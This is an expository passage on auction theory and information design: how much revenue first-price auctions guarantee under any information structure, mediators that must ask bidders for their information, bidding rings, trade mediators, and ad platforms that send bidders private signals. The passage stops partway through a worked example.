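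1. If r is below s, the bidder wins only when their own signal is the higher one, so the item is always worth s. The expected gain is √r · (s − r/3). Its slope in r is (s − r)/(2√r), which is positive, so the bidder loses by shading the bid further.
2. If r is above s, the bidder also wins in some cases where the rival's signal is higher, and the item is then worth the rival's signal. The expected gain is s√s + (r√r − s√s)/3 − r√r/3. The terms in r cancel and leave (2/3)·s√s.
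3. The gain in step 2 is the same for every r, and equals the gain from bidding s/3. Bidders are indifferent between the equilibrium bid and any higher bid up to 1/3, the highest bid the rival ever makes.

For example, a bidder with the signal 1/4 who bids 1/12 wins half the time, because the rival's signal is below 1/4 half the time. The bidder earns 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6 when they win, which is 1/12 on average. A bid of 1/3 always wins. The item is then worth 5/12 on average, so the bidder again earns 5/12 − 1/3 = 1/12. The bidder therefore gains nothing by raising their bid above the equilibrium bid of 1/12, even though their estimate of the item's value is five times as high.

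The mediator looks at the value v, picks one bidder at random and recommends a bid of v/3 to that bidder. It recommends a lower, random bid to the other. If v is 0.9, it tells the winner to bid 0.3 and, half the time, tells the loser to bid less than 0.075. The mediator has to keep the loser's bids spread out. If it always told the loser to bid 0, a winner who understood the scheme would bid slightly more than 0 and still win.

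### Why revenue cannot fall below 1/6

If bids are too low, a bidder can gain by outbidding the other. For example, if both bidders always bid 0, each wins half the time and gains 1/4 on average, but either could gain about 1/2 by bidding a cent. Bergemann and colleagues derive an exact limit on how low bids can be using only one family of deviations, called uniform upward deviations. In a uniform upward deviation to b, a bidder bids b whenever they would have bid less than b, and otherwise bids as before.

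Take any information structure and any equilibrium. Let X be the winning bid, and ignore ties.

1. When X would have been below b, the deviating bidder now wins for certain, pays b and gains v − b.
2. When X would have been above b, nothing changes. If the deviating bidder made the winning bid, it was already above b and stays as it was. If the rival made it, a bid of b still loses.
3. In equilibrium neither bidder gains from deviating. So for each of them, the average of v − b over the auctions with X below b is no more than what that bidder already earned in those auctions, counting 0 for the ones they lost.
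4. Add the conditions for the two bidders. One of them won each of these auctions and earned v − X, so 2·E[v − b | X < b] ≤ E[v − X | X < b].
5. Rearranging gives b ≥ ½·E[v | X < b] + ½·E[X | X < b].

By step 5, b must be at least halfway between the average winning bid below b and the average value of the items that sell for less than b. Losing bids do not appear in this condition.

Now let β(w) be the level that a share w of winning bids falls below. The auctions with a winning bid below β(w) make up a share w of all auctions. Their average value is lowest if they are the auctions with the lowest values, in which case it is w/2. Step 5 then gives

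β(w) ≥ w/4 + ½ × (average winning bid below β(w)).

Since bids are never negative, β(w) is at least w/4. The winning bids below β(w) therefore average at least w/8, which raises the lower bound on β(w) to w/4 + w/16 = 5w/16. Repeating the step with this higher bound gives 21w/64, and further rounds approach w/3. So β(w) ≥ w/3 for every w, and average revenue is at least the average of w/3 over [0,1], which is 1/6.

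The floor comes from only one kind of deviation, so in principle the other obedience conditions could have raised it. They do not, because the third structure is an equilibrium with winning bids of exactly v/3. Its bidders are indifferent to all higher bids, as they must be if every upward constraint holds with equality.

The limit is useful even when there is no mediator. Suppose two bidders share a common value that is uniform between 0 and an unknown maximum V, and an economist observes that winning bids average 100. Revenue lies between V/6 and V/2 whatever the bidders knew, so V lies between 200 and 600.

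A seller who faced the third structure and could change the rules could double the first-price auction's revenue, from 1/6 to 1/3, by posting a price. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2020), in *Countering the winner's curse*, found that if the item must always be sold, the best mechanism is a posted price set at the highest level that every bidder would accept. The most pessimistic bidder here has a signal of 0 and estimates the value at the rival's average signal, 1/3, so a price of 1/3 always sells. A second-price auction would not help, because it has an equilibrium in which both bidders bid their signals, and the lower signal, which sets the price, averages 1/6.

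### The general theorem

With N bidders whose values may differ, the same steps go through. Adding up the N conditions gives

N·b ≥ E[sum of the losing bidders' values | X < b] + E[X | X < b].

The winner's value cancels, because the winner already had the item. The limit on bids is therefore lowest when the losers' values are as low as possible, which happens when the bidder with the highest value wins. The limit then depends on the average of the other N − 1 values. If three bidders have values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, that average is 0.4.

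Bergemann and colleagues build the lowest distribution of winning bids from this average losing value. Let Q(x) be the probability that the average losing value is at most x. The signals are independent, and each is at most x with probability Q(x) to the power 1/N, so the highest signal has the distribution Q. The mediator sets the highest signal equal to the average losing value and sends it to the bidder with the highest value. Each bidder bids the expected value of the highest of the other N − 1 signals, given that it is below their own. When all bidders have the same value, this is the structure in which the common value equals the highest signal.

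The theorem has two parts:

- In every information structure and equilibrium, the probability that the winning bid is at most b is no greater than in this construction. This holds for every b, so it limits the whole distribution of winning bids as well as the average.
- If the prior treats the bidders symmetrically, some information structure and equilibrium attain the limit exactly, and the bidder with the highest value wins.

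Because that equilibrium is efficient, it also gives the bidders the most surplus they can get from a first-price auction. When the prior is not symmetric, revenue still cannot fall below the limit, but it may never fall that low.

A first-price auction thus guarantees the seller some revenue whatever the bidders know. A second-price auction does not, because it has equilibria with zero revenue even when bidders know their own values. In these equilibria, one bidder bids very high and the others bid nothing, though such bids are never better than bidding one's value and are sometimes worse. Bergemann and colleagues also consider other auctions that bring in the same revenue as the first-price auction when values are private, independent and symmetric. They report that none of them guarantees more revenue than the first-price auction across all information structures.

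### Independent values, known and unknown

When bidders' values differ, information affects who wins as well as the price. With two bidders whose values are independent and uniform on [0,1], as before, expected welfare is 2/3 if the bidder with the higher value always wins and 1/3 if the bidder with the lower value always wins. A mediator can achieve either extreme if bidders need not know their own values.

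The construction in the theorem gives the lowest revenue. The average losing value is now the lower of the two values, so Q(x) = 2x − x², and each signal is below x with probability √(2x − x²). Revenue equals the expected lower signal, which is twice the average signal minus the average of the higher one. The average signal is 1 − π/4, because the curve √(2x − x²) is a quarter of a circle. The higher signal averages 1/3. Revenue is therefore 5/3 − π/2, or about 0.096, less than a third of what the seller gets when each bidder knows their own value.

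At the other end, the seller can collect the full 2/3. Bergemann and colleagues describe a structure in which bidders have fairly precise information about the highest value but little about which of them has it. They bid so aggressively that they keep no surplus, yet the bidder with the higher value still wins.

Welfare is lowest when the mediator tells each bidder the rival's value and nothing about their own. The short introduction by Bergemann and colleagues describes bidders who bid their signal, but in a first-price auction this is not an equilibrium. If the rival bids their signal, which is the bidder's own value, a bid of b wins when that value is below b. The item is then worth b/2 on average and costs b, so the bidder would rather bid 0.

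In equilibrium, each bidder bids half the signal, which is the rival's value. If the rival does this, a bid of b wins when the bidder's own value is below 2b, so the item is worth b on average to a winner, which is exactly its price. Every bid from 0 to 1/2 therefore yields zero expected profit, and higher bids lose money, so bidding half the signal is a best response. The item always goes to the bidder with the lower value, because that bidder sees the higher signal and bids more. In a second-price auction, bidding the full signal would be an equilibrium, because a winner would pay exactly their own value.

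| Two bidders, independent values uniform on [0,1], first-price auction | Revenue | Bidders' total surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows only their own value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Lowest possible revenue | 0.096 | 0.571 | 2/3 |
| Highest possible revenue | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Each knows only the rival's value | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The seller earns 1/3 in both the first and the last row. Swapping the information eliminates the bidders' entire surplus without transferring it to anyone.

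The range of possible revenue is much narrower if bidders know their own values and the mediator can only add information about rivals. A bidder with value v can always bid v/2. If the rival does not bid more than their own value, this bid wins whenever the rival's value is below v/2, for an expected gain of at least v²/4. That averages 1/12 per bidder, so the two bidders together keep at least 1/6 of the total 2/3 available, measured in the same units, and the seller can collect at most 1/2. The lowest revenue is harder to find. Bergemann and colleagues give an exact formula only for the case where each bidder's value has two possible levels.

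Misallocation is also less severe. Bergemann and colleagues cite Syrgkanis and Tardos, who showed that a first-price auction with independent private values achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible welfare. In the uniform example, that keeps welfare above 0.42, whereas a mediator who can hide bidders' own values from them can lower it to 1/3.

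## A mediator that must ask bidders what they know

Many real mediators don't know everything the bidders know. An online marketplace may have inspected an item without seeing a bidder's own appraisal of it, and a trade association may know only what its members tell it. Such a mediator has to ask bidders for their information, and they will answer honestly only if it is in their interest.

### Three mediators and their constraints

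Bergemann and Morris compare an omniscient mediator with two weaker ones. All three can make their signals depend on the true state, such as an item's quality, but they differ in what they can do with the bidders' types.

- An omniscient mediator uses the types directly.
- A mediator with elicitation asks each bidder for their type and bases its recommendations on the answers.
- A mediator without elicitation cannot ask. It privately sends each bidder a list with one recommended bid for every type that bidder might have, such as "bid 30 if your appraisal was good and 10 if it was bad".

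An omniscient mediator's rule only has to satisfy obedience. With elicitation, bidders could also lie, and a bidder who has lied need not follow the recommendation that comes back. Let t_i be a bidder's true type and t_i′ any other report, and let δ be any plan that replaces each recommended bid b_i with a bid δ(b_i). A rule σ is incentive compatible if, for every t_i, t_i′ and δ,

Σ u_i(b_i, b₋ᵢ, θ) · σ(b_i, b₋ᵢ | t_i, t₋ᵢ, θ) · π(t | θ) · ψ(θ) ≥ Σ u_i(δ(b_i), b₋ᵢ, θ) · σ(b_i, b₋ᵢ | t_i′, t₋ᵢ, θ) · π(t | θ) · ψ(θ).

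The symbols mean the same as in the obedience inequality, but the sums now also run over the bidder's own recommendation, because a plan has to cover every bid the mediator might recommend. The condition reduces to obedience when t_i′ equals t_i, and to honesty by bidders who follow recommendations when δ leaves every bid unchanged. It also covers double deviations, in which the bidder misreports and then disobeys.

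Without elicitation there is nothing to lie about, but each bidder sees more. Let ℓ_i be the list sent to bidder i, ℓ_i(t_i) its entry for type t_i, and φ(ℓ_i, ℓ₋ᵢ | θ) the probability of the lists when the state is θ. For every type t_i, list ℓ_i and other bid b_i′, the bidder must be willing to follow their entry:

Σ u_i(ℓ_i(t_i), ℓ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), θ) · φ(ℓ_i, ℓ₋ᵢ | θ) · π(t | θ) · ψ(θ) ≥ Σ u_i(b_i′, ℓ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), θ) · φ(ℓ_i, ℓ₋ᵢ | θ) · π(t | θ) · ψ(θ).

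The probability φ does not depend on anyone's type. The mediator can correlate the lists it sends to different bidders, but it cannot make one bidder's recommendation depend on another bidder's type.

Each mediator can do everything the next weaker one can. A mediator that asks bidders for their types can achieve anything a mediator with lists can, by drawing the same lists and telling each bidder only the entry for the type they reported. A bidder who lied would see only one entry, and anything they could do with it they could also have done after seeing the whole list. An omniscient mediator can achieve the same results as one that asks, because the elicitation condition includes obedience.

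### A lie that pays only with disobedience

An example with one bidder shows the gaps between the three mediators. It adapts an example by Bergemann and Morris about a firm choosing between a large and a small investment. The bidder can buy a large lot, a small lot or nothing. The lots are equally likely to be good or bad. After paying the price, the bidder gains 0.9 from a good large lot and loses 1 from a bad one, or gains 0.6 from a good small lot and loses 0.5 from a bad one. The bidder has a private hint about the quality, which is right with probability 0.7. The mediator can make its recommendation depend on the quality, but does not see the hint.

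If a bidder reports a good hint, the mediator always recommends the large lot. If the bidder reports a bad hint, the mediator recommends the large lot half the time when the quality is good, and otherwise recommends buying nothing.

| What a bidder with a good hint does | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Reports honestly and buys the large lot | 0.33 |
| Reports honestly and buys the small lot instead | 0.27 |
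| Reports a bad hint and follows the recommendation | 0.315 |
| Reports a bad hint, buys the large lot when told to, and buys the small lot when told not to buy | 0.375 |

After a good hint, the quality is good with probability 0.7. Complying yields 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.33, and switching to the small lot yields 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.27, so the rule is obedient. A bidder who lies and obeys buys the large lot only when it is good, and then only half the time, which yields 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315. This is less than 0.33, so a bidder who is going to obey also does better by being honest.

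The double deviation, lying and then disobeying, breaks the rule. A bidder with a good hint who lies and hears "do not buy" knows that the quality is good with probability 0.35/0.65 and bad with probability 0.3/0.65. Buying the small lot anyway adds 0.35 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06 to the 0.315 from lying and obeying. An honest bidder with a good hint always hears "large" and learns nothing. Lying gives the bidder information about the quality, which is worth having only if the bidder then disobeys. A bidder with a bad hint has no reason to lie, because honesty yields 0.135 and lying yields nothing.

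An omniscient mediator could use this rule, since nobody could lie to it. A mediator that has to ask bidders for their hints could repair the rule by giving less information to those who report a bad hint. If it recommends the large lot to them in a fraction x of the cases where the quality is good, the double deviation yields 0.27 + 0.21x, so x can be at most 2/7.

The mediator could also make honesty more rewarding. It cannot pay the bidder, but it can provide more useful information: when a bidder reports a good hint and the quality is bad, it can sometimes advise the bidder not to buy. Suppose it still recommends the large lot in a share s of those cases and otherwise keeps the original rule. Honesty then yields 0.63 − 0.3s, which is at least 0.375 if s is at most 0.85.

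A mediator that can only send lists has to reveal more. When the quality is good, it sends "large whatever your hint" half the time and "large after a good hint, nothing after a bad one" the other half. When the quality is bad, it sends the second message with probability s and otherwise says not to buy whatever the hint. Suppose s is 0.8 and a bidder with a good hint receives the second message. The quality is good with weight 0.35 and bad with weight 0.24, so the large lot yields 0.075 and the small lot 0.09. The bidder therefore disobeys and buys the small lot, although the same rule works for a mediator that asks. With lists, s can be at most 0.7.

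| Mediator | Largest share s of bad-quality cases in which bidders with a good hint still buy the large lot |
|---|---|
| Omniscient | 1 |
| With elicitation | 0.85 |
| Without elicitation | 0.7 |

No bidder buys the small lot under any of these rules, but if the mediator could withdraw it, the original rule would work for all three mediators. A liar who heard "do not buy" could then gain only 0.015 by buying the large lot, for a total of 0.33, the same as from honesty. Bergemann and Morris prove that with one player, two actions and two states, double deviations add no constraint beyond honesty and obedience, and asking achieves nothing that lists could not. Both results can fail with a third action, and the second can also fail with a third state or a second player.

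The gaps also depend on the hint's accuracy. As accuracy falls towards 1/2, all three sets of feasible rules grow towards the set for a bidder with no hint. As it rises towards 1, they shrink to a single outcome, in which the bidder buys exactly when the quality is good.

### Communication equilibrium

Since 1982, Myerson had studied mediators that ask players for information and recommend actions, under the name of communication in games. His revelation principle for that setting combines the revelation principles for reports and for recommendations. Whatever conversation the players have before they act, a mediator can produce the same outcome by collecting their types in private and recommending an action to each, so that everyone reports honestly and obeys.

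A rule of this kind is a communication equilibrium if the mediator has no information of its own and can only pass on, combine or blur what players tell it. Bergemann and Morris also let the mediator condition on a state that the players do not know.

In 1993 Forges defined five versions of correlated equilibrium for games in which players have private information. All five assume a mediator with no information of its own. The Bayesian solution corresponds to the omniscient mediator above, communication equilibrium to the mediator with elicitation, and strategic form correlated equilibrium to the mediator without elicitation. The other two definitions require that a player's recommendation reveal nothing about the other players' types, and they have no natural interpretation as a mediator's problem. Every strategic form correlated equilibrium satisfies the other four definitions, and anything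 that satisfies any of the five is a Bayesian solution. But a rule that reveals nothing about other players' types need not be a communication equilibrium, since it can still give players a reason to lie.

Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, show that an omniscient mediator can be modeled as one that must ask for information. They add an imaginary player who knows everything and has no action to take, and the mediator asks that player. The ordinary revelation principle for reports and recommendations then applies, and the mediator ends up knowing everything. The argument extends to games with several stages if the mediator can make a new recommendation after every possible history, including one in which somebody has disobeyed a recommendation.

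### Bidding rings in second-price auctions

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete. Its members may appoint a centre, which collects their values and coordinates their bids. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) distinguishes a centre that controls its members' bids from one that can only recommend them. A centre that only recommends is a mediator that elicits bidders' values and has no information of its own, although the paper's centre can also collect and distribute payments before the auction.

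Their definition of incentive compatibility accounts for double deviations, in which a member lies and then ignores the recommended bid. They first work out each member's best bid after every possible report, true or false. They then require that the recommended bid be the best one after an honest report, and that an honest report be best for a member who will bid optimally afterwards. Honesty and obedience can therefore be separate conditions, as long as the honesty condition assumes that a member who lies will then make their best bid.

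In a second-price auction, a ring can eliminate all competition among its members just by recommending bids. Suppose two ring members and one outsider have independent values uniform on [0,1]. The ring's centre recommends that the member with the higher report bid their value and that the other bid 0. A member with value v expects to gain v²/2 when bidding against only the outsider. The centre charges the member with the higher report r²/2, where r is the other member's report, and pays each member a fixed 1/24, which balances its budget on average.

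Take values of 0.8 and 0.4.

- The honest high member gains 0.32 at the auction and pays 0.08, which leaves 0.24.
- If this member reports a value below 0.4, the other member gets the recommendation to bid and bids 0.4. The liar owes nothing, and can still go to the auction and bid 0.8.
- The liar then wins whenever the outsider's value is below 0.8 and pays 0.4 or the outsider's value, whichever is higher. The average gain is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.24, the same as for honesty.

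The double deviation gains nothing, because the charge equals the extra amount the high member would have paid at the auction if the other member had competed. Each member's expected gain rises from 1/12 to 1/8.

### Why first-price auctions are harder to rig

In a first-price auction, a ring profits only if its strongest member bids less than usual. A member who was told to stay out can then beat that bid and win the item cheaply. Marshall and Marx prove that a centre that only recommends bids cannot eliminate competition among ring members in this format, even with payments. It has to let several members submit bids that are close together, a pattern that investigators could look for. A centre that controls the bids can eliminate the competition in both first-price and second-price auctions, but members who can bid through a stand-in reduce the ring's profits in first-price auctions.

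Āzacis and Vida (2010), in *Collusive Communication Schemes in a First-Price Auction*, study a centre that cannot collect payments or control bids. Two bidders have independent values of 0 or 1. Suppose that each value is 0 with probability 1/4, and that tied bids go to the bidder with the higher value, or are split evenly if the values are equal. Without a centre, a bidder with value 1 expects a gain of 0.25, and the seller's expected revenue is 0.5625.

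If the centre knows the values, it can help the bidders. When only one bidder has value 1, the centre sends that bidder signal A. When both do, it sends A to one of them at random and B to the other. In equilibrium, a bidder with signal A bids at most b with probability 0.4/(1 − b), and so bids 0 with probability 0.4. A bidder with signal B bids at most b with probability (2/3) · b/(1 − b). Nobody bids above 0.6.

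1. A bidder with signal B knows that the rival has signal A. A positive bid of b wins with probability 0.4/(1 − b) and gains 1 − b, so it yields 0.4 on average.
2. A bidder with signal A faces a rival with value 0 with probability 0.4, and a rival with signal B otherwise. A bid of b yields (1 − b) × (0.4 + 0.4 · b/(1 − b)), which is also 0.4.

Both bidders are willing to follow the scheme, and revenue falls to 0.3375, 40% less than without a centre.

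The scheme fails if the centre has to ask bidders for their values. Suppose a bidder with value 1 reports 0. A rival with value 1 then always receives signal A, and bids 0 with probability 0.4. If the liar also bids 0, as the centre expects, the liar beats every rival with value 0 and wins half the ties with rivals of value 1. The expected gain is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4, which is no better than reporting honestly. But a liar who bids a cent beats every rival who bids 0, and gains almost 0.55.

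Āzacis and Vida prove that when the signals about the two bidders are generated independently, whether public or private, no scheme that relies on bidders' reports gives them more than they would get without a centre. The two bidders therefore cannot collude just by talking to each other either. For correlated signals, like A and B, they conjecture the same, and cite a linear-programming proof that the gains from collusion vanish as the smallest step between bids shrinks. The published version, Azacis and Vida (2015), *Collusive communication schemes in a first-price auction*, adds that signals unrelated to the values cannot help the bidders, so the centre needs to learn the values, which it cannot do in these cases.

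The centre can solve the problem if it can stop members from bidding more than the value they reported. A bidder who reports 0 then has to bid 0, so the lie is no longer profitable. The cap never affects an honest bidder. Checks on members' reports could also deter lying. The Sugar Institute, a trade association of American sugar refiners, collected and shared members' data from 1928 to 1936, and the economists Genesove and Mullin found that the members did not misreport. Āzacis and Vida infer that audits of members' accounts must have played an important role.

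### A proof that covers every scheme

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays their own bid whether or not they win. *Communication equilibria in all-pay auctions* (Pavlov, 2009) proves that when such an auction has two symmetric bidders and no reserve price, no scheme based on reports can change the outcome. The proof rests on one double deviation, which runs as follows when values are uniform on [0,1].

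1. A bidder can report a random value, drawn from the prior, and then ignore the recommendation and bid β. The rival's bids then follow their usual overall distribution, so β wins with at least probability G(β), the overall chance that the rival bids less than β. In any communication equilibrium, a bidder with value v must therefore gain U(v) ≥ v·G(β) − β.
2. Without a mediator, a bidder with value v bids v²/2. Setting β = v²/2 gives G(v²/2) ≤ U(v)/v + v/2.
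3. The rival's average bid is the area between G and 1. By step 2, it is at least the average of v − v²/2 − U(v), which is 1/3 minus the bidder's average gain.
4. Adding this up for both bidders shows that payments and gains together average at least 2/3. Their sum is the welfare the auction creates, which cannot exceed 2/3. The bidder with the higher value must therefore always win, and the payment formula fixes the rest.

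The argument does not rely on a description of the mediator's scheme, so it applies to schemes of any complexity. When two bidders' values have different distributions, the same deviation gives a lower bound on welfare but does not determine the outcome.

Laboratory bidders are less strategic than the theory assumes. In the experiment *Collusion through communication in auctions*, talking before the auction lowered prices by a small but significant amount in both first-price and second-price auctions. When bidders could also send each other money afterwards, the price was zero in over 70% of the auctions in both formats. The theory predicts that allowing these payments has no effect, because purely selfish bidders would never make them. Bidders did lie in the expected direction, most often by understating their values, as the paper's appendix reports. The bidders talked directly to one another,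 so the experiment does not test private recommendations from a mediator.

### Trade mediators with no information of their own

An estate agent or a used-car platform mediates between two parties who each know something the other does not. *Optimal Mediation Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, by Fan, Shen and colleagues, studies how much such a mediator can earn if it starts out knowing neither party's private information. The seller knows the item's quality q, and the buyer knows their own taste t. Both report to the mediator, which recommends "trade" or "no trade" to both and sets each party a price that depends only on that party's own report. More rounds of conversation or extra fees would not raise its revenue.

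Fan and colleagues claim that no mechanism can combine incentive compatibility, obedience and informativeness. They use "incentive compatibility" for honest reporting alone, though their test for it includes double deviations. "Informative" means that the mediator recommends trade in some cases and not in others. The result holds under these conditions:

- Quality and taste are independent.
- The buyer's value is α(q)·t, where α is positive and rises with quality.
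- The seller's cost is kq with k > 0, so better items cost more.
- Trade takes place if and only if both parties agree, and the mediator cannot block it.
- Each party must prefer to decline after "no trade", on the assumption that the other party would agree.

The proof starts with the seller, who knows their own cost and so learns nothing useful from a recommendation. If the price exceeds the cost, the seller wants to trade regardless of the recommendation. Sellers can also report whichever quality brings the highest price and then agree to trade, so all sellers who trade must receive the same price. The mediator can therefore only set a single quality cut-off, recommending trade below it and advising against trade above it.

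Hearing "trade" then lowers the buyer's estimate of quality, and hearing "no trade" raises it. Suppose that q and t are uniform between 1 and 2, that the buyer's value is q·t, and that the cut-off is 1.5. Quality averages 1.25 after "trade" and 1.75 after "no trade". A buyer with t = 1 accepts after "trade" only if the price is at most 1.25, and a buyer with t = 2 declines after "no trade" only if the price is at least 3.5. No single price meets both conditions. The mediator cannot charge different buyers different prices, because they all have the same chance of trading and would all report whatever led to the lowest price. The same conflict arises at every cut-off.

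The theorem depends on the last condition in the list, which is stronger than the usual meaning of obedience. The usual condition assumes that everyone else follows their recommendations. A buyer who hears "no trade" then expects the seller to decline, so agreeing to trade would change nothing, and the usual condition holds automatically. Under that definition, a mediator without the power to block trade could do everything that one with that power can do. A mediator might still want the stronger condition, because if both parties would gain from trading at the named prices, each declines only because they expect the other to decline. The theorem therefore shows that informative mediation is fragile when the parties can trade against advice, not that it has no equilibrium.

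Fan and colleagues find two ways around this problem while keeping the rest of their model. One is to assume that the seller's cost does not depend on quality. The mediator can then recommend trade when quality is high and pay the seller exactly that cost, which leaves the seller indifferent to whether trade happens. In their example, q and t are again uniform between 1 and 2, and the cost is 2. The mediator recommends trade when q is at least 1/(t − 1), and charges the buyer 2 + 1/(2(t − 1)). A buyer with t = 1.75 trades when quality is at least 4/3, pays about 2.67, and gains 1/6 on average. The tempting double deviation is to report t = 2, which brings the lowest price, 2.5, and to trade every time. This would yield 1.75 × 1.5 − 2.5 = 0.125, so honesty is better. Buyers with weaker tastes pay more per trade because a recommendation to trade signals higher quality to them.

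The other solution is to let the mediator block the trade. *Revenue Maximization Mechanisms for an Uninformed Mediator with Communication Abilities* (Fan and Shen, 2024) also covers this case, on the grounds that handling the negotiation and paperwork alone would be too expensive for the parties. The cut-off is then reversed, so the mediator recommends trade when quality is low. With costs of 1.5q in the same example, items with quality above 1.5 never sell, even though a buyer with t = 2 values each of them at a third more than it costs. Sellers of good items stay out, as in a market for lemons, where the better goods disappear because buyers cannot judge quality.

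Fan and Shen point out that the mediator can also lose money on individual trades, because each price depends on only one party's report. In the example, the mediator recommends a trade between a buyer with t = 1.8, who pays about 1.84, and a seller with quality 1.05, who receives about 1.87.

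## Signals that also tell bidders about their rivals

Economists call values interdependent when learning what rivals know would change a bidder's estimate of its own value. A mediator can make private values behave this way by basing each bidder's signal on everyone's values. A rival's signal and bid then both contain information about the bidder's own value. Winning does too, because it shows that every rival bid less.

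### When winning is news

Suppose two bidders receive independent signals, each uniform on [0,1], and the item is worth the higher of the two signals to both of them. Bergemann and colleagues credit this model to Bulow and Klemperer (2002) and use the same idea to find the lowest revenue in a first-price auction. A bidder with signal s has the higher signal with probability s, and the item is then worth s. Otherwise it is worth the rival's signal, which averages (1 + s)/2. The bidder's estimate of the item's value is therefore s² + (1 − s)(1 + s)/2 = (1 + s²)/2.

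If both bidders bid their estimates in a second-price auction, a bidder with signal 0.5 bids 0.625 and wins when the rival's signal is below 0.5. The item is then worth exactly 0.5. The price is the rival's estimate, which is always at least 0.5, so this winner always overpays, by 1/24 on average. Bidders with signals below about 0.55 lose money on average when they win. This is an example of the winner's curse, in which the item is worth less to the winner than they had estimated before the auction.

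Now suppose both bid their signals.

- A winner with signal s gets an item worth s and pays the rival's signal, which is lower. Bidding less would give up some of these gains.
- Bidding more than s adds only auctions in which the rival's signal is higher. The item is then worth the rival's signal, which is also the price, so these wins gain nothing.

Neither bidder gains by deviating, although both bid less than their estimates.

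If the item is instead worth the lower of the two signals, bidding the signal is still an equilibrium. A bidder with signal 0.5 bids 0.5 even though they estimate the value at 0.375. The winner pays the rival's signal, which equals the item's value, so the seller captures the full surplus.

| Common value | Estimate after signal s | Equilibrium bid | Revenue | Bidders' total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
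| Higher of the two signals | (1 + s²)/2 | s | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lower of the two signals | s − s²/2 | s | 1/3 | 0 |

Mares and Harstad (2005), in *Ex-Post Full Surplus Extraction, Straightforwardly*, prove that when bidders share a common value, a simple auction extracts the full surplus if the highest signal adds no information about that value beyond the losing signals. This holds even when signals are independent. If the highest signal does add information and signals are independent, no mechanism can extract the full surplus. For example, with three independent signals, the seller can extract the full surplus if the common value is their median, but not if it is their average.

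### Best against any rival, or only against an honest one

Bidding the estimate is a dominant strategy when signals are independent and each is about only the bidder's own value. In the highest-signal example, bidding s is only an equilibrium strategy, because it is best against a rival who bids their signal but can be a mistake against one who doesn't.

Suppose the rival bids only half their signal. A bidder with signal 0.2 who bids 0.2 then wins only if the rival's signal is below 0.4, and so misses, for example, an item worth 0.8 at a price of 0.4. Bidding 0.5 would win every time and add 0.21 to the average gain. This bidder therefore needs a correct belief about how the rival turns signals into bids, while a dominant strategy would require no beliefs about rivals.

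If the rival bids their signal, bidding s is best whatever that signal is, so a bidder who saw it before bidding would still bid s. Economists call this an ex post equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues relabel each signal as the bid it leads to, and call a bidder truthful if they bid their signal. A truthful bidder in this sense is following a recommendation, and the bid can be far from what they think the item is worth.

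### A platform that informs some bidders and not others

Badanidiyuru, Bhawalkar and Xu (2017), in *Targeting and Signaling in Ad Auctions*, study a platform that runs second-price auctions and knows how much each web user is worth to each advertiser. If the platform sends every advertiser the same signal, rivals' bids give an advertiser no new information, and bidding its estimated value remains a dominant strategy. Private signals can greatly raise or lower revenue.

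In one example, two cases are equally likely: either bidder 1 values the item at 1 and bidder 2 values it at 2, or both value it at 7. The platform tells bidder 2 which case it is and tells bidder 1 nothing. Bidder 2 bids their value. Bidder 1 expects the item to be worth 4 on average, but a bid of 4 wins only when the item is worth 1 to bidder 1 and costs 2. Bidder 1 therefore bids less than 2, and any bid below 2 is consistent with equilibrium. Revenue is at most 2, whereas informing both bidders would bring in 4 on average.

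Another example has the opposite effect. Its numbers depend on a small probability, set to 0.01 here.

| | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user (probability 0.99) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Rare user (probability 0.01) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

No public signal earns the platform more than 0.03. If the platform instead tells bidders 2 and 3 everything and bidder 1 nothing, bidders 2 and 3 bid their values. Bidder 1 does not want to outbid bidder 3 for an ordinary user, but would gain 0.01 by outbidding bidder 2 for a rare one. Any bid between 0.99 and 1 is therefore optimal for bidder 1, even though it is more than 30 times bidder 1's estimate. When the user is ordinary, bidder 3 wins and pays bidder 1's bid. The platform collects at least 0.99 of a total surplus of 1.

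Badanidiyuru and colleagues generalize this trick. In a rare case, some bidder has a reason to bid high. That bidder cannot tell the rare case from the ordinary one, so the high bid sets the price in both. Their theorem assumes that the platform knows all the values, that each bidder's value can be 0, and that every combination of possible values can occur. The platform can then collect all the surplus except an arbitrarily small amount and any part of the strongest bidder's value that no rival could match. For example, if the strongest bidder's value can reach 10 and no rival's can exceed 8, the price cannot exceed 8.

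The theorem covers even the equilibrium that is worst for the platform, provided that bidders who have a dominant strategy use it. But the incentives the theorem relies on can be tiny. Bidder 1 earns 0.0001 per auction by bidding 0.99 or more. If it bid the estimate instead, it would lose that 0.0001 and the platform would lose about 0.96. The high bid would also lose bidder 1 money on average if bidder 3 bid 0.98 instead of 1 in just one of every 9,000 auctions for ordinary users.

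### Full extraction with independent signals

These schemes work by giving bidders different but correlated signals, which also let an advertiser infer what the platform told its rivals. That is a privacy problem if the signals come from data about users. Liu and colleagues therefore ask what a seller can achieve when signals must be independent of one another. *Private Private Information* (2021) defines such signals and distinguishes them from signals that are independent given the true state. For example, if two appraisers each judge a painting correctly 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their signals are independent given the true state but still correlated, because the appraisers agree 82% of the time. In the highest-signal example, the signals are independent, but not given the true state, because someone who knew the value and saw that one signal was lower would know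 the other exactly.

Liu and colleagues show that independence does not protect bidders. Their design follows two principles:

- Winner-Dominance: the bidder with the highest signal always has the highest value. If everyone bids their signal, the right bidder wins.
- No-Rent Winner: given all the signals, the winner's expected value equals the second-highest signal. If everyone bids their signal, that is the price, so the winner gains nothing on average.

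Their example has two bidders with independent values uniform on [0,1]. The seller's procedure amounts to this:

1. Take the higher of the two values, h, and draw a number L uniformly between 1/2 and (1 + h)/2.
2. Draw another number H uniformly between L and 1.
3. Send H to the bidder with the higher value and L to the other.

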